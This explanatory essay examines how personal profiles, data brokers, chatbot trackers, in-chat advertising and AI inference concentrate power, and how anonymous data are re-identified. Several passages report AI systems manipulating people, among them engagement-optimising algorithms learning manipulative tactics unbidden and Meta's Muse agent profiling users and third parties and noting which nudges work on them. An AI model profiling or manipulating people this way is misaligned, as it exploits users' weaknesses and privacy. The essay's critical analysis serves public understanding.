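# Personal profiles, AI manipulation and the concentration of power

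## What is a personal profile, and why might it give AI power over people?

A personal profile is a set of records about one identifiable person, together with whatever a company, a government or a machine has inferred from them. Shops, banks, phone companies, hospitals and tax offices all keep such records, and many of them buy or exchange more. For a long time, the volume of records limited their use, because nobody had the staff to read ten years of one customer's records, let alone every customer's. AI systems can read them cheaply. Some can also act on the result, by choosing an advertisement, writing a message or putting a name on a list for inspection. People disagree about whether this gives the systems, or the people who run them, real power over individuals, partly because they use words like "profile" and "manipulate" loosely.

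### Records, inferences and an identity

Records are things that a person or device observed, such as a payment, a location or a search. Inferences are guesses about things nobody observed, usually with a probability attached. The remaining part of a profile is a link to an identity, such as a name, phone number or device identifier, which ties the records to one person and makes it possible to reach her.

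Hanne, an invented example, is 52 and runs the dispatch desk of a haulage firm. On Monday her bank logs a payment to a florist. On Tuesday a weather app on her phone records her location as a hospice from six until nearly midnight. On Wednesday she searches for how long probate takes. On Thursday her pharmacy loyalty card records a purchase of blood-pressure tablets, and that night someone is using her streaming account at ten past three. On Saturday she asks a chatbot for help with a eulogy, and its memory feature, which stores facts about users, saves a note that her father has died.

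Six companies now each hold a piece of information about Hanne's week, and most of the pieces are ambiguous. The flowers could be for a birthday, and she could be a volunteer at the hospice. But she used the same email address for the loyalty card, the streaming account and the chatbot, and the same phone number for the bank account and the app. *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?*, an online forum post, describes such identifiers as keys, because anyone who holds two databases that share one can match their records. From the combined data, someone could infer that Hanne is grieving, sleeping badly, treating high blood pressure and perhaps about to inherit a house. The last inference could be wrong, since no record mentions a house and her father may have rented.

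Longitudinal data, gathered about the same person over months or years, add a baseline of what is normal for that person. Streaming at three in the morning stands out if someone hasn't been online past eleven at night in six years, but not if they work nights. Years of data also reveal recurring behaviour and how a person responds to offers. Hanne, for example, forgets to renew her prescription every winter, when the haulage firm is busiest, and she ignores most offers but opens the ones that arrive late in the evening. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) makes the general point that profiles often contain thousands of data points per person, and that the patterns in them help advertisers detect when and how to intervene. Profiles also expose fears and hardships particular to one person, in addition to the mental shortcuts that nearly everybody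 shares.

Political philosophers use the term "automated influence" for the whole process of using AI to collect, combine and analyse people's data and then deliver targeted interventions meant to shape what they do. The term is morally neutral. It covers both a search engine that ranks results by a user's interests and a casino that looks for people who cannot stop gambling, and the change in behaviour may serve the user, the operator or both. Finer distinctions are needed to tell which cases are acceptable.

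### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion is changing someone's mind or behavior by giving reasons the person can examine and reject. Coercion is changing someone's behavior through threats or penalties, whatever the person believes. Manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides.

These definitions stay close to those in *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which gives the example of a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. If she argues that summer shoppers come in the evening, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them. If she threatens to fire anyone who goes home, she is coercing them. If she makes that threat without the authority to carry it out, she is manipulating them, because they make their choice with a false belief about their options. A coerced person still makes the decision and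 can explain afterwards that she had no acceptable alternative, whereas a manipulated person cannot give a true account of why she acted. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, likewise describes coercion as usually open and blunt, and includes an employer's threat of dismissal as well as the state's use of force.

A manipulator can work without lying, by using a true but irrelevant fact, a slanted framing or someone's guilt about a recent event. Susser and colleagues say manipulative practices are hidden, exploit a vulnerability and are targeted, though they treat only hiddenness as necessary. Targeting makes the wrong worse, because an attempt that fits one person's weak points more closely should be more likely to work. A personal profile can help a manipulator achieve that fit.

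Not everyone accepts that manipulation must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, points to nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which people ordinarily call manipulative even though the target can hardly fail to notice them. Susser and colleagues answer that a target who sees the pressure either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist and doesn't, which makes it persuasion by bad reasons. This answer is a little strained when applied to ordinary cases, such as a teenager nagging a parent for a phone. The disagreement matters in practice because a label explaining why a person is seeing a message would solve the problem if secrecy is all that is wrong, but may do very little if the problem is the use of a weakness. AI research has not settled the question either. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*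 (2026) defines manipulation by the exploiting of vulnerabilities and adds only that it "often" operates covertly.

### Two hard cases

At 2:30 a.m., three nights after the funeral, Hanne sees an advertisement from a company that buys houses for cash. The advertisement is truthful and states the terms, including the low price. A model selected her and the hour because recently bereaved people who are awake at night accept low offers more often.

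Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates manipulation from persuasion by saying that manipulation deceives people. The advertisement would not count as manipulation under that definition, which suggests the definition is too narrow. Hanne can inspect the offer, but she doesn't know why it has arrived now, and the company is relying on her exhaustion. Two examples in *Online Manipulation* also suggest this. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Susser and colleagues judge that aiming advertisements at such moments would be manipulative beyond doubt, but note that Facebook denied doing it. Uber, the ride-hailing company, sent its drivers messages such as "you’re $10 away from making $330" as they tried to log off. Susser and colleagues do not count these as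 manipulation, since the pressure was neither hidden nor much targeted. They would worry if Uber used its knowledge of drivers to secretly send the same messages when each driver's bills were due.

The case is harder if a bereavement charity uses the same model to reach Hanne at the same hour, with the timing still hidden. Susser and colleagues would probably still object, because they hold that friends who covertly plant articles about the calories in alcohol are manipulating a drinker, even if she agrees she should stop. If the definition also requires manipulation to exploit a weakness, the answer depends on whether the charity is using her exhaustion or has merely found her when she needs help, and people will reasonably disagree about that.

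In the health reminder example, Hanne has asked her pharmacy's app to help with her prescription, and in November it tells her that her tablets run out on Thursday. The app uses nearly everything the house buyer used: years of records, a known weakness and a well-chosen moment. But Hanne asked for the message, knows why it comes and can switch it off, and it helps her remember instead of profiting from her forgetfulness. It resembles the nutrition label, which Susser and colleagues give as an example of a nudge that is not manipulative. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) lists this kind of knowledge, such as a patient's medical history, among the benefits of language models that adapt to one user. The risks it lists include profiling, over-reliance and the exploitation of users for political or commercial ends. It warns that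 benefit and risk are hard to separate, since users may come to depend on a model because it is especially useful.

Small changes could turn the reminder into manipulation or coercion. Suppose a model infers that Hanne's father died of a stroke and that fear will work on her this month, so the pharmacy mentions strokes in the message without telling her why. That is manipulation for her own good. Sunstein allows that such an act might be right, as when someone manipulates a spouse into avoiding a serious health risk. Susser and colleagues accept that a benefit can justify manipulation, but insist on weighing it against the harm to the person's self-government. If her insurer instead obtains the refill records and raises her premium after every lapse, that is coercion, which requires neither secrecy nor insight into her feelings.

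### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that profiles are dangerous in combination with AI runs as follows:

1. Organisations can gather data on most people and join them.
2. AI systems can draw usable predictions from those data.
3. The predictions give whoever acts on them more influence or control over the person.
4. That gain goes to few hands.

The conclusion is that profiles and AI together concentrate power, meaning that control over others shifts to fewer people or organisations, with fewer checks on them. This conclusion depends on all four premises. If the third fails, large databases may still violate privacy, but they do not give anyone new control over others. If only the fourth fails, many actors can use profiles and AI to influence one another, which would be a different problem from concentrated power.

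Premise three is the most sharply disputed. The forum post on privacy asserts, almost as an axiom, that a manipulator needs a good simulation of the target and that more data make a better simulation. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI systems persuade people but doubts that this gives them much influence outside experiments, because getting someone's attention is harder than making a good argument once you have it. He reports that in a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK, adapting the answers to each participant's attitudes and demographics "did not do very much".

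That evidence concerns only one of two routes by which a profile could give an actor control over people. In the influence route, the actor uses persuasion or manipulation to change what people want or believe. The selection route involves singling people out for reward or punishment without trying to change their minds. They might be given or refused a loan, audited for tax, put on a watch list, or marked up or down in a government rating scheme of the kind called social credit. Errors in the profile affect the two routes differently. If the house buyer wrongly infers that Hanne is about to inherit, it wastes an advertisement, but if a benefits office wrongly infers that she is hiding an inheritance and stops a payment, she still loses the money. "Usable" in premise two therefore cannot simply mean "accurate", because a poor prediction can still control someone when an official decision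 is based on it.

Most of the examples so far involve people who use an AI system they control to get something, such as a sale, a vote or a quiet population. But an AI system might also influence people without anyone having asked it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that, without an agreed definition of manipulation and reliable ways to measure it, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever raises engagement or sales. Such an algorithm could easily settle on tactics that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. Susser and colleagues require intent, so on their account the system would not be manipulating anybody. Other philosophers don't require intent,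 or they blame designers for taking too little care. Whether the system's behavior counts as manipulation matters less to the person being influenced than to deciding who is responsible.

The least developed of these combinations is an AI system selecting people for its own purposes. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) called the coercive capabilities of AI systems largely hypothetical. Officials or managers who use an AI system to choose whom to coerce need only a prediction and the authority they already have.

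### The amplifier test

An AI system may be very persuasive, and a government very powerful, without profiles having much to do with it. To isolate the profile's share, one can subtract:

*amplification = effect achieved with the profile − effect achieved without it*

This amplifier test compares results with and without the profile, keeping the actor, the AI system and the task the same. Comparing a personalised chatbot with a leaflet would attribute the chatbot's own effect to the profile. In the study that Simon describes, conversations with AI moved people's attitudes by around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers usually report such shifts in percentage points, where one percentage point is a difference of one on a 0–100 scale. A rise from 40% to 44% is therefore four percentage points, although it is also a 10 percent increase. If a chatbot moved people by 10 points without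 their profiles and by 11 with them, the amplification would be one point. An average gain of one point could mean that everybody moved one point further, or that one person in twenty moved twenty points further and the profiles made no difference to the rest.

When an actor uses profiles to select people, the effect to measure is how accurately and completely it finds the people it is looking for. Suppose that 100 of a bank's 10,000 customers have just lost a relative, and that a model using profiles flags 150 customers, 60 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged customers who are correctly flagged, is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Its recall, the share of bereaved customers it finds, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Picking 150 customers at random would give a precision of about 1%, so the profiles add about 39 percentage points. The model also wrongly flags 90 people, which matters far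 more if the bank is freezing accounts than if it is sending condolence cards.

The version without the profile is hard to specify, because a model that has never seen Hanne's data has still learned from other people's. A commenter on the forum post, who had worked for several years on machine learning for advertising, argued that most people fall into groups, and that matching someone to a group is enough to choose a tactic for them. Another commenter distinguished the danger that an AI system models a particular person from the danger that it builds a general model of human behaviour from the millions of people who do not guard their data. The amplifier test measures the first danger. If the second accounts for most of the risk, Hanne could withhold all her records and gain very little protection.

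## What do companies know about a person, and what can be inferred from it?

Hanne's bank, pharmacy and chatbot each have data about part of her week. They seldom need to exchange it with each other, because other companies collect and combine such data as a business.

### Brokers, auctions and trackers

Data brokers collect and sell data on people they have no direct dealings with. *Data Brokers and Sensitive Data on US Individuals* (Sherman, 2021) found that Oracle, Epsilon and others openly advertised platforms to which dozens or thousands of companies contribute data on individuals. Several brokers also advertised that they could locate a particular person using driving licence records or phone location.

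To join the records, a broker needs an identity graph, a huge table that links each person's email addresses, phone numbers, devices and home addresses. According to the blog post *Data Brokers Part 1*, the two largest advertising groups now each want their own graph. Omnicom owns Acxiom, and Publicis is buying LiveRamp for $2.2 billion. Customers of the cloud company Snowflake can request Acxiom's data much as they would request a software subscription.

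Outsiders can see little of this trade. California requires data brokers to register, and after the state published its 2026 list, EPIC, an American privacy organisation, counted 33 that reported selling data to foreign actors. Some of them then said they had filled in the form wrongly, and EPIC points out that others may have mistakenly failed to report such sales. Profiles can also pick up false records. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) describes a woman whose Social Security number leaked from a broker. Thieves opened accounts in her name, and her credit report ended up listing wrong addresses and describing her as the criminals' "known associate". She then had trouble getting a mortgage.

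Advertising auctions spread data faster. When Hanne opens her weather app, the app's advertising partner sends a description of the ad space, her device and often her location to many bidders, who have a fraction of a second to bid and receive the description even if they lose. Experian's *How new OpenRTB specs support transparent identity resolution* explains that the technical standard for these auctions now lets buyers see how each user or device ID was created and who added it. Experian, which sells an identity graph, expects more of these IDs to be inferred as browsers restrict cookies (the small files that let a company recognise a returning browser). An inferred ID is a guess, for example that a phone and a laptop have the same owner.

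Trackers are scripts from outside companies that a website or app embeds to measure its traffic or advertising. A typical script collects the page's address and title, and may collect what people type into forms. On a news site, the title is a headline, so it can reveal, for example, that someone read about probate. On a chatbot's site, the title may describe the user's conversation.

### What chatbots pass on

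Most chatbots summarise each conversation in a short title and use it as the web page's title. A tracking script that collects page titles therefore collects a summary of the user's question. To measure how often this happens, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, opened accounts on 42 chatbot websites in May 2026, typed in prepared questions and searched the outgoing traffic for the text. Twenty-one of the sites sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's words verbatim.

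A tracker usually identifies a visitor only by a cookie number, so its record is pseudonymous until an email address ties it to a person. Among the 25 general-purpose chatbots, 13 leaked a conversation title or a question, and eight of those sent both the conversation and the registration email address to the same company. Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta together received more than 70% of the tracker traffic from these 25 sites. The specialised chatbots were no more private. Health chatbots passed on a message about anxiety and sleeplessness, and a legal assistant called AI Lawyer sent Meta and ByteDance the conversation title and the email address in a single request.

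Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request, so a more cautious user might leak less data. They could not observe what the receiving companies did with the data. They think the leaks were inadvertent and resulted from running ordinary web scripts on unusually private pages. ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers in question before the second stage of the experiment.

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues at the Spanish institute IMDEA Networks, covered fewer services but included phone apps. It examined the websites of nine leading chatbot services and the Android apps of the eight that have one. It identified 44 outside organisations, and every service used at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots, often together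 with a lasting identifier for the user. Some trackers started only after the user accepted optional cookies, so the consent banner makes a difference.

*Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that 15 of 20 chatbots shared the web addresses of conversations or chat identifiers with advertising, analytics or social media companies. Oliveira and colleagues found that several providers put no access control on some conversation pages, so a tracker that has the address of such a page can open it and read the entire exchange.

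### Advertising inside the chatbot

A chatbot company that sells advertising doesn't need trackers to learn what its users talk about. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, the advertisements were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the advertising business covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, and that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week.

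ChatGPT shows advertisements below its answers to users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and the system then runs an auction. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the system always uses the current conversation, and also uses past chats and saved memories if the user has left personalisation on. OpenAI does not place advertisements near conversations about health or politics, and at first it did not offer personalised ones in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

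OpenAI promises that advertisers receive only total views and clicks, never chats, memories, names or email addresses. This protects the conversation, but advertisers can still benefit from profiles they never see, because OpenAI matches advertisements to users for them. The limit on what advertisers receive may also be changing. On 27 October StackAdapt, a Canadian advertising company, announced that its clients could show more advertisements, on television and other websites, to people who had viewed one in ChatGPT. Rijo (2026) points out in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display* that StackAdapt did not explain how it learns who saw the advertisement. A click would be easy to record because it takes the person to the advertiser's own site, but a view happens entirely inside ChatGPT, so it is hard to see how StackAdapt could identify viewers if OpenAI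 shares only totals.

Meta had already gone further. Since 16 December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its other services. Meta (2025) gave the example of a chat about hiking leading to advertisements for boots. Meta excludes conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects from advertising, and it combines data only across accounts that the user has linked. MacRumors (2025) noted that people could opt out only by not using the AI, and that the change did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea at launch. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Instagram's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, so avoiding the AI may not be enough.

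The most detailed known profile of this sort comes from Muse, the personal assistant that Meta released in September 2026. Muse can read a user's email and messages. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes internal instructions under which Muse updates files every hour on the user and the people she mentions, including people who have never used Muse. The files cover how these people met, their disputes and their alliances. The instructions also direct Muse to infer goals the user has not stated and to note which prompts work on the user, giving the example "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". Meta did not dispute the findings. It says the data do not go to its advertising system and that users can export the files or tell Muse to forget things. According to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026),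 several American states opened an investigation in November into reports that Muse profiled users and showed some of them other people's bank balances.

### What ChatGPT writes down about its users

Few outsiders have seen what a chatbot's memory stores about a large number of people. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses data donated by 80 ChatGPT users, who requested copies of their own data under the GDPR, the European data protection law that gives people this right. Sixty-five of the 80 had saved memories, with 2,050 entries in all.

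ChatGPT created 96% of the memory entries without being asked to remember anything, which OpenAI's policy allows for information that may be useful later. About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained types of data that the GDPR specially protects, most often health data. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should not save sensitive facts unless asked, yet 35% of participants had health information in their ChatGPT memories.

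Dash and colleagues also found psychological information in 52% of entries, but they counted any entry that mentions a mental state. In nearly three-quarters of these, the state was a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Other entries were much more intimate, such as a note that a user feels lonely despite having friends and family. Both kinds tend to stay true for months, so they are more useful than a passing mood to someone building a profile.

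The memories mostly reflect what people said. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appear somewhere in the user's history, though that history includes earlier memories. The average is 47% when the entry is compared only with the message that triggered it. A language model judged 77% of entries to be stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% to be logical inferences, and 9% to be weakly supported or unsupported. When one participant asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved a memory that the user likes Nirvana, which is a reasonable guess but isn't marked as one.

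These percentages are rough. The donors were regular users recruited through a paid survey site, mostly from the United States and Europe, and nearly three-quarters were men. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did the labelling. On personal data it agreed with the human checkers 74% of the time, while they agreed with each other 88% of the time. On psychological content the agreement was 93%. OpenAI has since updated ChatGPT's memory to let it refer to past chats directly, so a list of saved notes understates what it can draw on.

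### Guessing what nobody recorded

A company can also infer things that a person never told anyone. The best-known demonstration is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), for which Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel collected the Facebook Likes and questionnaire answers of 58,466 American volunteers. They arranged the Likes in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each Like, then compressed the columns into 100 dimensions that capture which Likes tend to occur together. They then used regression to estimate each trait from a person's position on those dimensions.

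The model could tell black from white users 95% of the time, gay from straight men 88% of the time, and Democrats from Republicans 85% of the time. The clues were often indirect. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, and one of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking curly fries.

The 88% means that if someone picks one gay and one straight man at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. Suppose someone runs the model on 1,000 men, 50 of them gay, and sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags a tenth of the straight men. If the scores in each group follow the usual bell curve, the model will flag about 32 of the 50 gay men and 95 straight men, so about three out of four men it flags will be straight.

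Two years later Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared judgments based on Likes with human judgments in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). They measured accuracy as the correlation between the judgments and people's own answers to a personality questionnaire, with 1 being a perfect match. The computer reached 0.56 on average and Facebook friends 0.49. With 10 Likes it did better than a work colleague, with 150 better than a family member, and with 300 about as well as a spouse. The friends filled in only a short questionnaire, which may have lowered their score a little. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the differences between people, so neither the computer nor the friends were very accurate.

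These methods needed data from thousands of people with known traits before they could infer anyone else's. Language models don't need that data because they have already learned how people of different ages, places and jobs write. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, age, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. One of their examples is a comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. They estimated that the model was about 100 times cheaper than human investigators and 240 times faster. Human readers supplied the answers used to score the guesses, so the test covered only attributes that a careful person could find in the text.

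Accuracy in that study rose with the size of the model, from 51% for the smallest version of Llama 2 to 66% for the largest. Models have improved a great deal since, and companies now build this kind of inference into products, as the Muse files show. It also no longer requires a leading model. For a tool that rewords questions to reveal less, Dash and colleagues gave three freely downloadable models a few examples from five users and had them write memories for everybody else, which took well under half a second per message. In a manual check, more than three-quarters of the results closely resembled ChatGPT's own. Anyone who holds a person's messages can therefore produce such notes cheaply.

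### Where prediction fails

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020) reports the Fragile Families Challenge, in which sociologists tested whether a long record of a person's life can be used to predict how it will turn out. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child, with interviews and tests up to age nine that produced nearly 13,000 variables. The organisers gave 160 teams these data, plus the age-15 results for half the families, and asked them to predict six outcomes for the rest, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

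They scored the teams with a standard measure:

*R² = 1 − (squared error of the model ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)*

A perfect forecast scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored around 0.2 for grades and material hardship and around 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model that used four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well. By the amplifier test, thousands of further facts about a family added very little to those four. The teams tended to mispredict the same families whatever technique they used, which suggests that a better algorithm would not have helped much.

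More data might have improved the predictions. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and separated errors that a larger sample or better questions could reduce from errors that no data collected in advance could remove. A few thousand families is a small sample by commercial standards, so a company with records on millions of people might predict more accurately.

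A more recent attempt is the "digital twin", a language model that is given a great deal of information about a real person and then answers new questions as that person would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues built twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports that these twins matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that this figure is the twin's accuracy divided by the participant's own accuracy on the same questions, since a model can't be expected to predict people better than they predict themselves. A larger public dataset, Twin-2K-500, holds over 500 answers per person. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), its twins are right 71.7% of the time, or 87.7% of the human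 benchmark, which means that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. The same twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers had measured in the real participants.

Those high scores need to be compared with how well a model does without the profile. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) made that comparison on new kinds of questions, using a scale on which 1 means that every answer matches exactly. Twins with the full personal record scored 0.748, and twins that knew only demographic facts such as age and sex scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random answers scored 0.629. The twins could therefore have guessed nearly everything they got right about a person from her demographic group. *Mind the Gaps* adds that the Twin-2K-500 twins vary much less than real people do, as one would expect if they rely on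 what is typical of a group.

Park and colleagues had found that the interviews helped, since their twins reached only about 71% of the human benchmark with demographics alone. The results probably differ because the studies asked different questions. Park and colleagues mainly tested their twins on a survey of social attitudes, many of which will come up in a two-hour interview about someone's life. The interview may reveal much less about how she responds to an unfamiliar experiment. Better methods could still narrow the gap. Training a model on a person's observed behaviour, instead of only describing her to it, has improved predictions in some settings.

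### Traits, single choices and more years of data

A little arithmetic explains why a model can estimate a trait well and still fail to predict what the person does next. Suppose that a trait, say thrift, accounts for 5% of the variation in any one purchase, and that circumstances which change from purchase to purchase account for the rest. The circumstances partly cancel out when one averages many purchases. The share of the variation in the average that comes from the trait is

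*n × 0.05 ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × 0.05)*

where *n* is the number of purchases. It comes to about 34% for 10 purchases, 84% for 100 and 98% for 1,000. A shop with years of receipts can therefore know almost exactly how thrifty Hanne is. But thrift still explains only 5% of her next purchase, and no number of old receipts will change that. The 5% is invented, and real circumstances do not cancel so neatly, but the pattern holds whenever a trait has a small influence on many separate acts.

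Life outcomes are even harder to predict than traits. A trait has already left thousands of traces in a person's data by the time anyone tries to predict it, but an eviction may depend on an illness and on decisions by a boss and a landlord, none of which had happened when the data was collected.

More years of data therefore help with some predictions much more than others. They improve estimates of stable traits until there is little left to learn. They help a great deal with predicting habits, such as Hanne's late refills, because a longer record contains earlier instances of the same behavior. But after a break in routine, old records can mislead because they describe the person in different circumstances.

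Little is known outside the companies that hold commercial records about how much those records add in practice. The 500 answers behind a digital twin are broad but cover a short period, and *Synthetic Personalities* noted in June 2026 that published work still lacked twins built from the customer and loyalty-card data that companies routinely collect. But many uses of a profile do not require a prediction. The company that wants to buy Hanne's father's house cannot predict whether she will sell. It only has to find out that someone has died, and one clue is that her phone was at a hospice on Tuesday evening.

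## Can a person be identified from data that carry no name?

The phone at the hospice is useful to a house buyer only if the buyer can connect it to Hanne. That is easy when two databases share her phone number or email address. But many datasets contain neither, because their publishers or sellers removed the names and contact details. Data protection laws generally stop applying once data count as anonymous. Re-identification means linking such data to the person they describe. If re-identification is easy, organisations can join many more records about Hanne than those that share an identifier.

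### Counting bits

A bit measures how far a fact narrows a search. One bit halves the number of candidates, so singling out one person among N takes log₂ N bits. For 340 million Americans, that is about 28.3 bits. Three ordinary facts together provide more:

| Fact | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 1 |
| Birth date | about 28,500 (365 days × 78 years) | 14.8 |
| Postal area (five-digit ZIP code) | about 32,000 | 15 |
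| All three | about 1.8 billion | 30.8 |

Roughly 12,000 Americans share any given full birth date, and about as many live in a typical ZIP code. But there are more than five possible combinations of birth date, ZIP code and sex for every American, so few people share all three with anyone else.

The sum assumes that the three facts are independent and that all their values are equally common, neither of which is quite true. Women live longer than men, so sex and age are related, and some ZIP codes have far more residents than others. Cook acknowledges such simplifications in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* and arrives at 29.7 bits, which is still enough to identify a person.

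Even when there are enough bits to give everyone a different combination, some people may share one. If there were exactly as many combinations as people, and they were assigned at random, some combinations would belong to nobody and others to two or three people. The chance that nobody else shared yours would be only about 37%. With more than five combinations per person, it rises to about 83%, but the real figure is lower because people are concentrated in certain ZIP codes.

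The best-known estimate is higher. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, concluded from the 1990 census that the three facts probably made 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) unique. For each ZIP code and age group, she compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. If the residents did not outnumber the combinations, she counted every resident as unique. There are 4,380 combinations for people aged 19 to 24, so she would count all 4,380 people of that age in a ZIP code as unique, although only about 37% of them would actually be. AboutMyInfo, a project that Sweeney leads, now describes the 87% as a maximum on its page *How unique am I?*

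Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, allowed for people who share a birth date by chance and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the difference from Sweeney's result without the details of her method, but Sweeney's counting rule probably accounts for much of it.

Even the lower figure means that three facts found on many forms single out most Americans. The risk falls quickly if the facts are less exact. When Golle replaced the full birth date with the year of birth, only 0.2% of people were unique, and the typical person under 50 was one of about 200 with the same details. The risk rises when the data cover more years. In *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics*, El Emam, Buckeridge and colleagues (2011) studied a quarter of Montreal's population, including changes of address over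 time, and found that the combination of birth date and several years of postal codes was unique for almost everybody.

### From a unique record to a name

To identify the person behind a unique record, someone has to find the same facts listed with a name. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It contained the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. She identified the medical records of William Weld, a former governor of the state, by matching such a list with medical data that carried no names.

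She later tried the method on the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers share their DNA for research. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of the 1,130 volunteers her team reviewed had given all three facts, and that she named 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct. The other 58% presumably included people who were missing from the voter lists and other public records she used, or whose three facts also matched somebody else.

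### The Netflix attack

A publisher can blur a few demographic facts, for example by giving only the year of birth, but this works much less well for records of behaviour, which may contain hundreds of entries per person. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with dates but without names, and offered a million dollars for a better way to predict ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find her record.

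The attacker starts with a few films that the target has seen, roughly how she rated them and roughly when. An algorithm compares these with every record in the dataset and adds points for each film with a similar rating and date. Films that few people have rated earn more points, because they narrow the search further:

*weight of a film = 1 ÷ log(number of subscribers who rated it)*

A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.

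Some record always comes top, even if the target isn't in the data at all. The algorithm therefore accepts the best match only if it clearly beats the runner-up:

*(highest score − second-highest score) ÷ standard deviation of all scores > 1.5*

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 and the best record scores 9. If the runner-up scores 5, the algorithm accepts the match, but if the runner-up scores 8, it reports no match. Netflix had published records for only about an eighth of its subscribers, so false matches were a real danger. To check the rule, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the search again. The algorithm usually reported, correctly, that there was no match.

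An attacker needed to know very little about a person to single out their record. With eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks, an attacker could single out 99% of records. With two ratings and dates accurate to within three days, the figure was 68%. Without any dates, an attacker who knew six out of eight less popular films could still single out 84%.

In these simulations, the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix data itself. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tested the method with outside information, using the public ratings of a few dozen people on IMDb, a film website that restricts bulk copying. They found two matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidate. For nearly all the other people, the gap was no more than 2. They couldn't confirm the two matches, though gaps that large are very unlikely to arise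 by chance. They call the test a proof of concept and say it doesn't show how many IMDb users could be identified. One of the matched Netflix records revealed a man's opinions of films about politics, religion and gay life, none of which he had rated in public.

### Phones, samples and sceptics

Location data are similarly revealing. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed that four points, each a place and a time, singled out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million (recounted in Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*). Hanne's four points could place her at her home, the haulage depot, the pharmacy and the hospice. The share varies from place to place, and *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* put it at nearly 75% for the Chinese city of Shenzhen.

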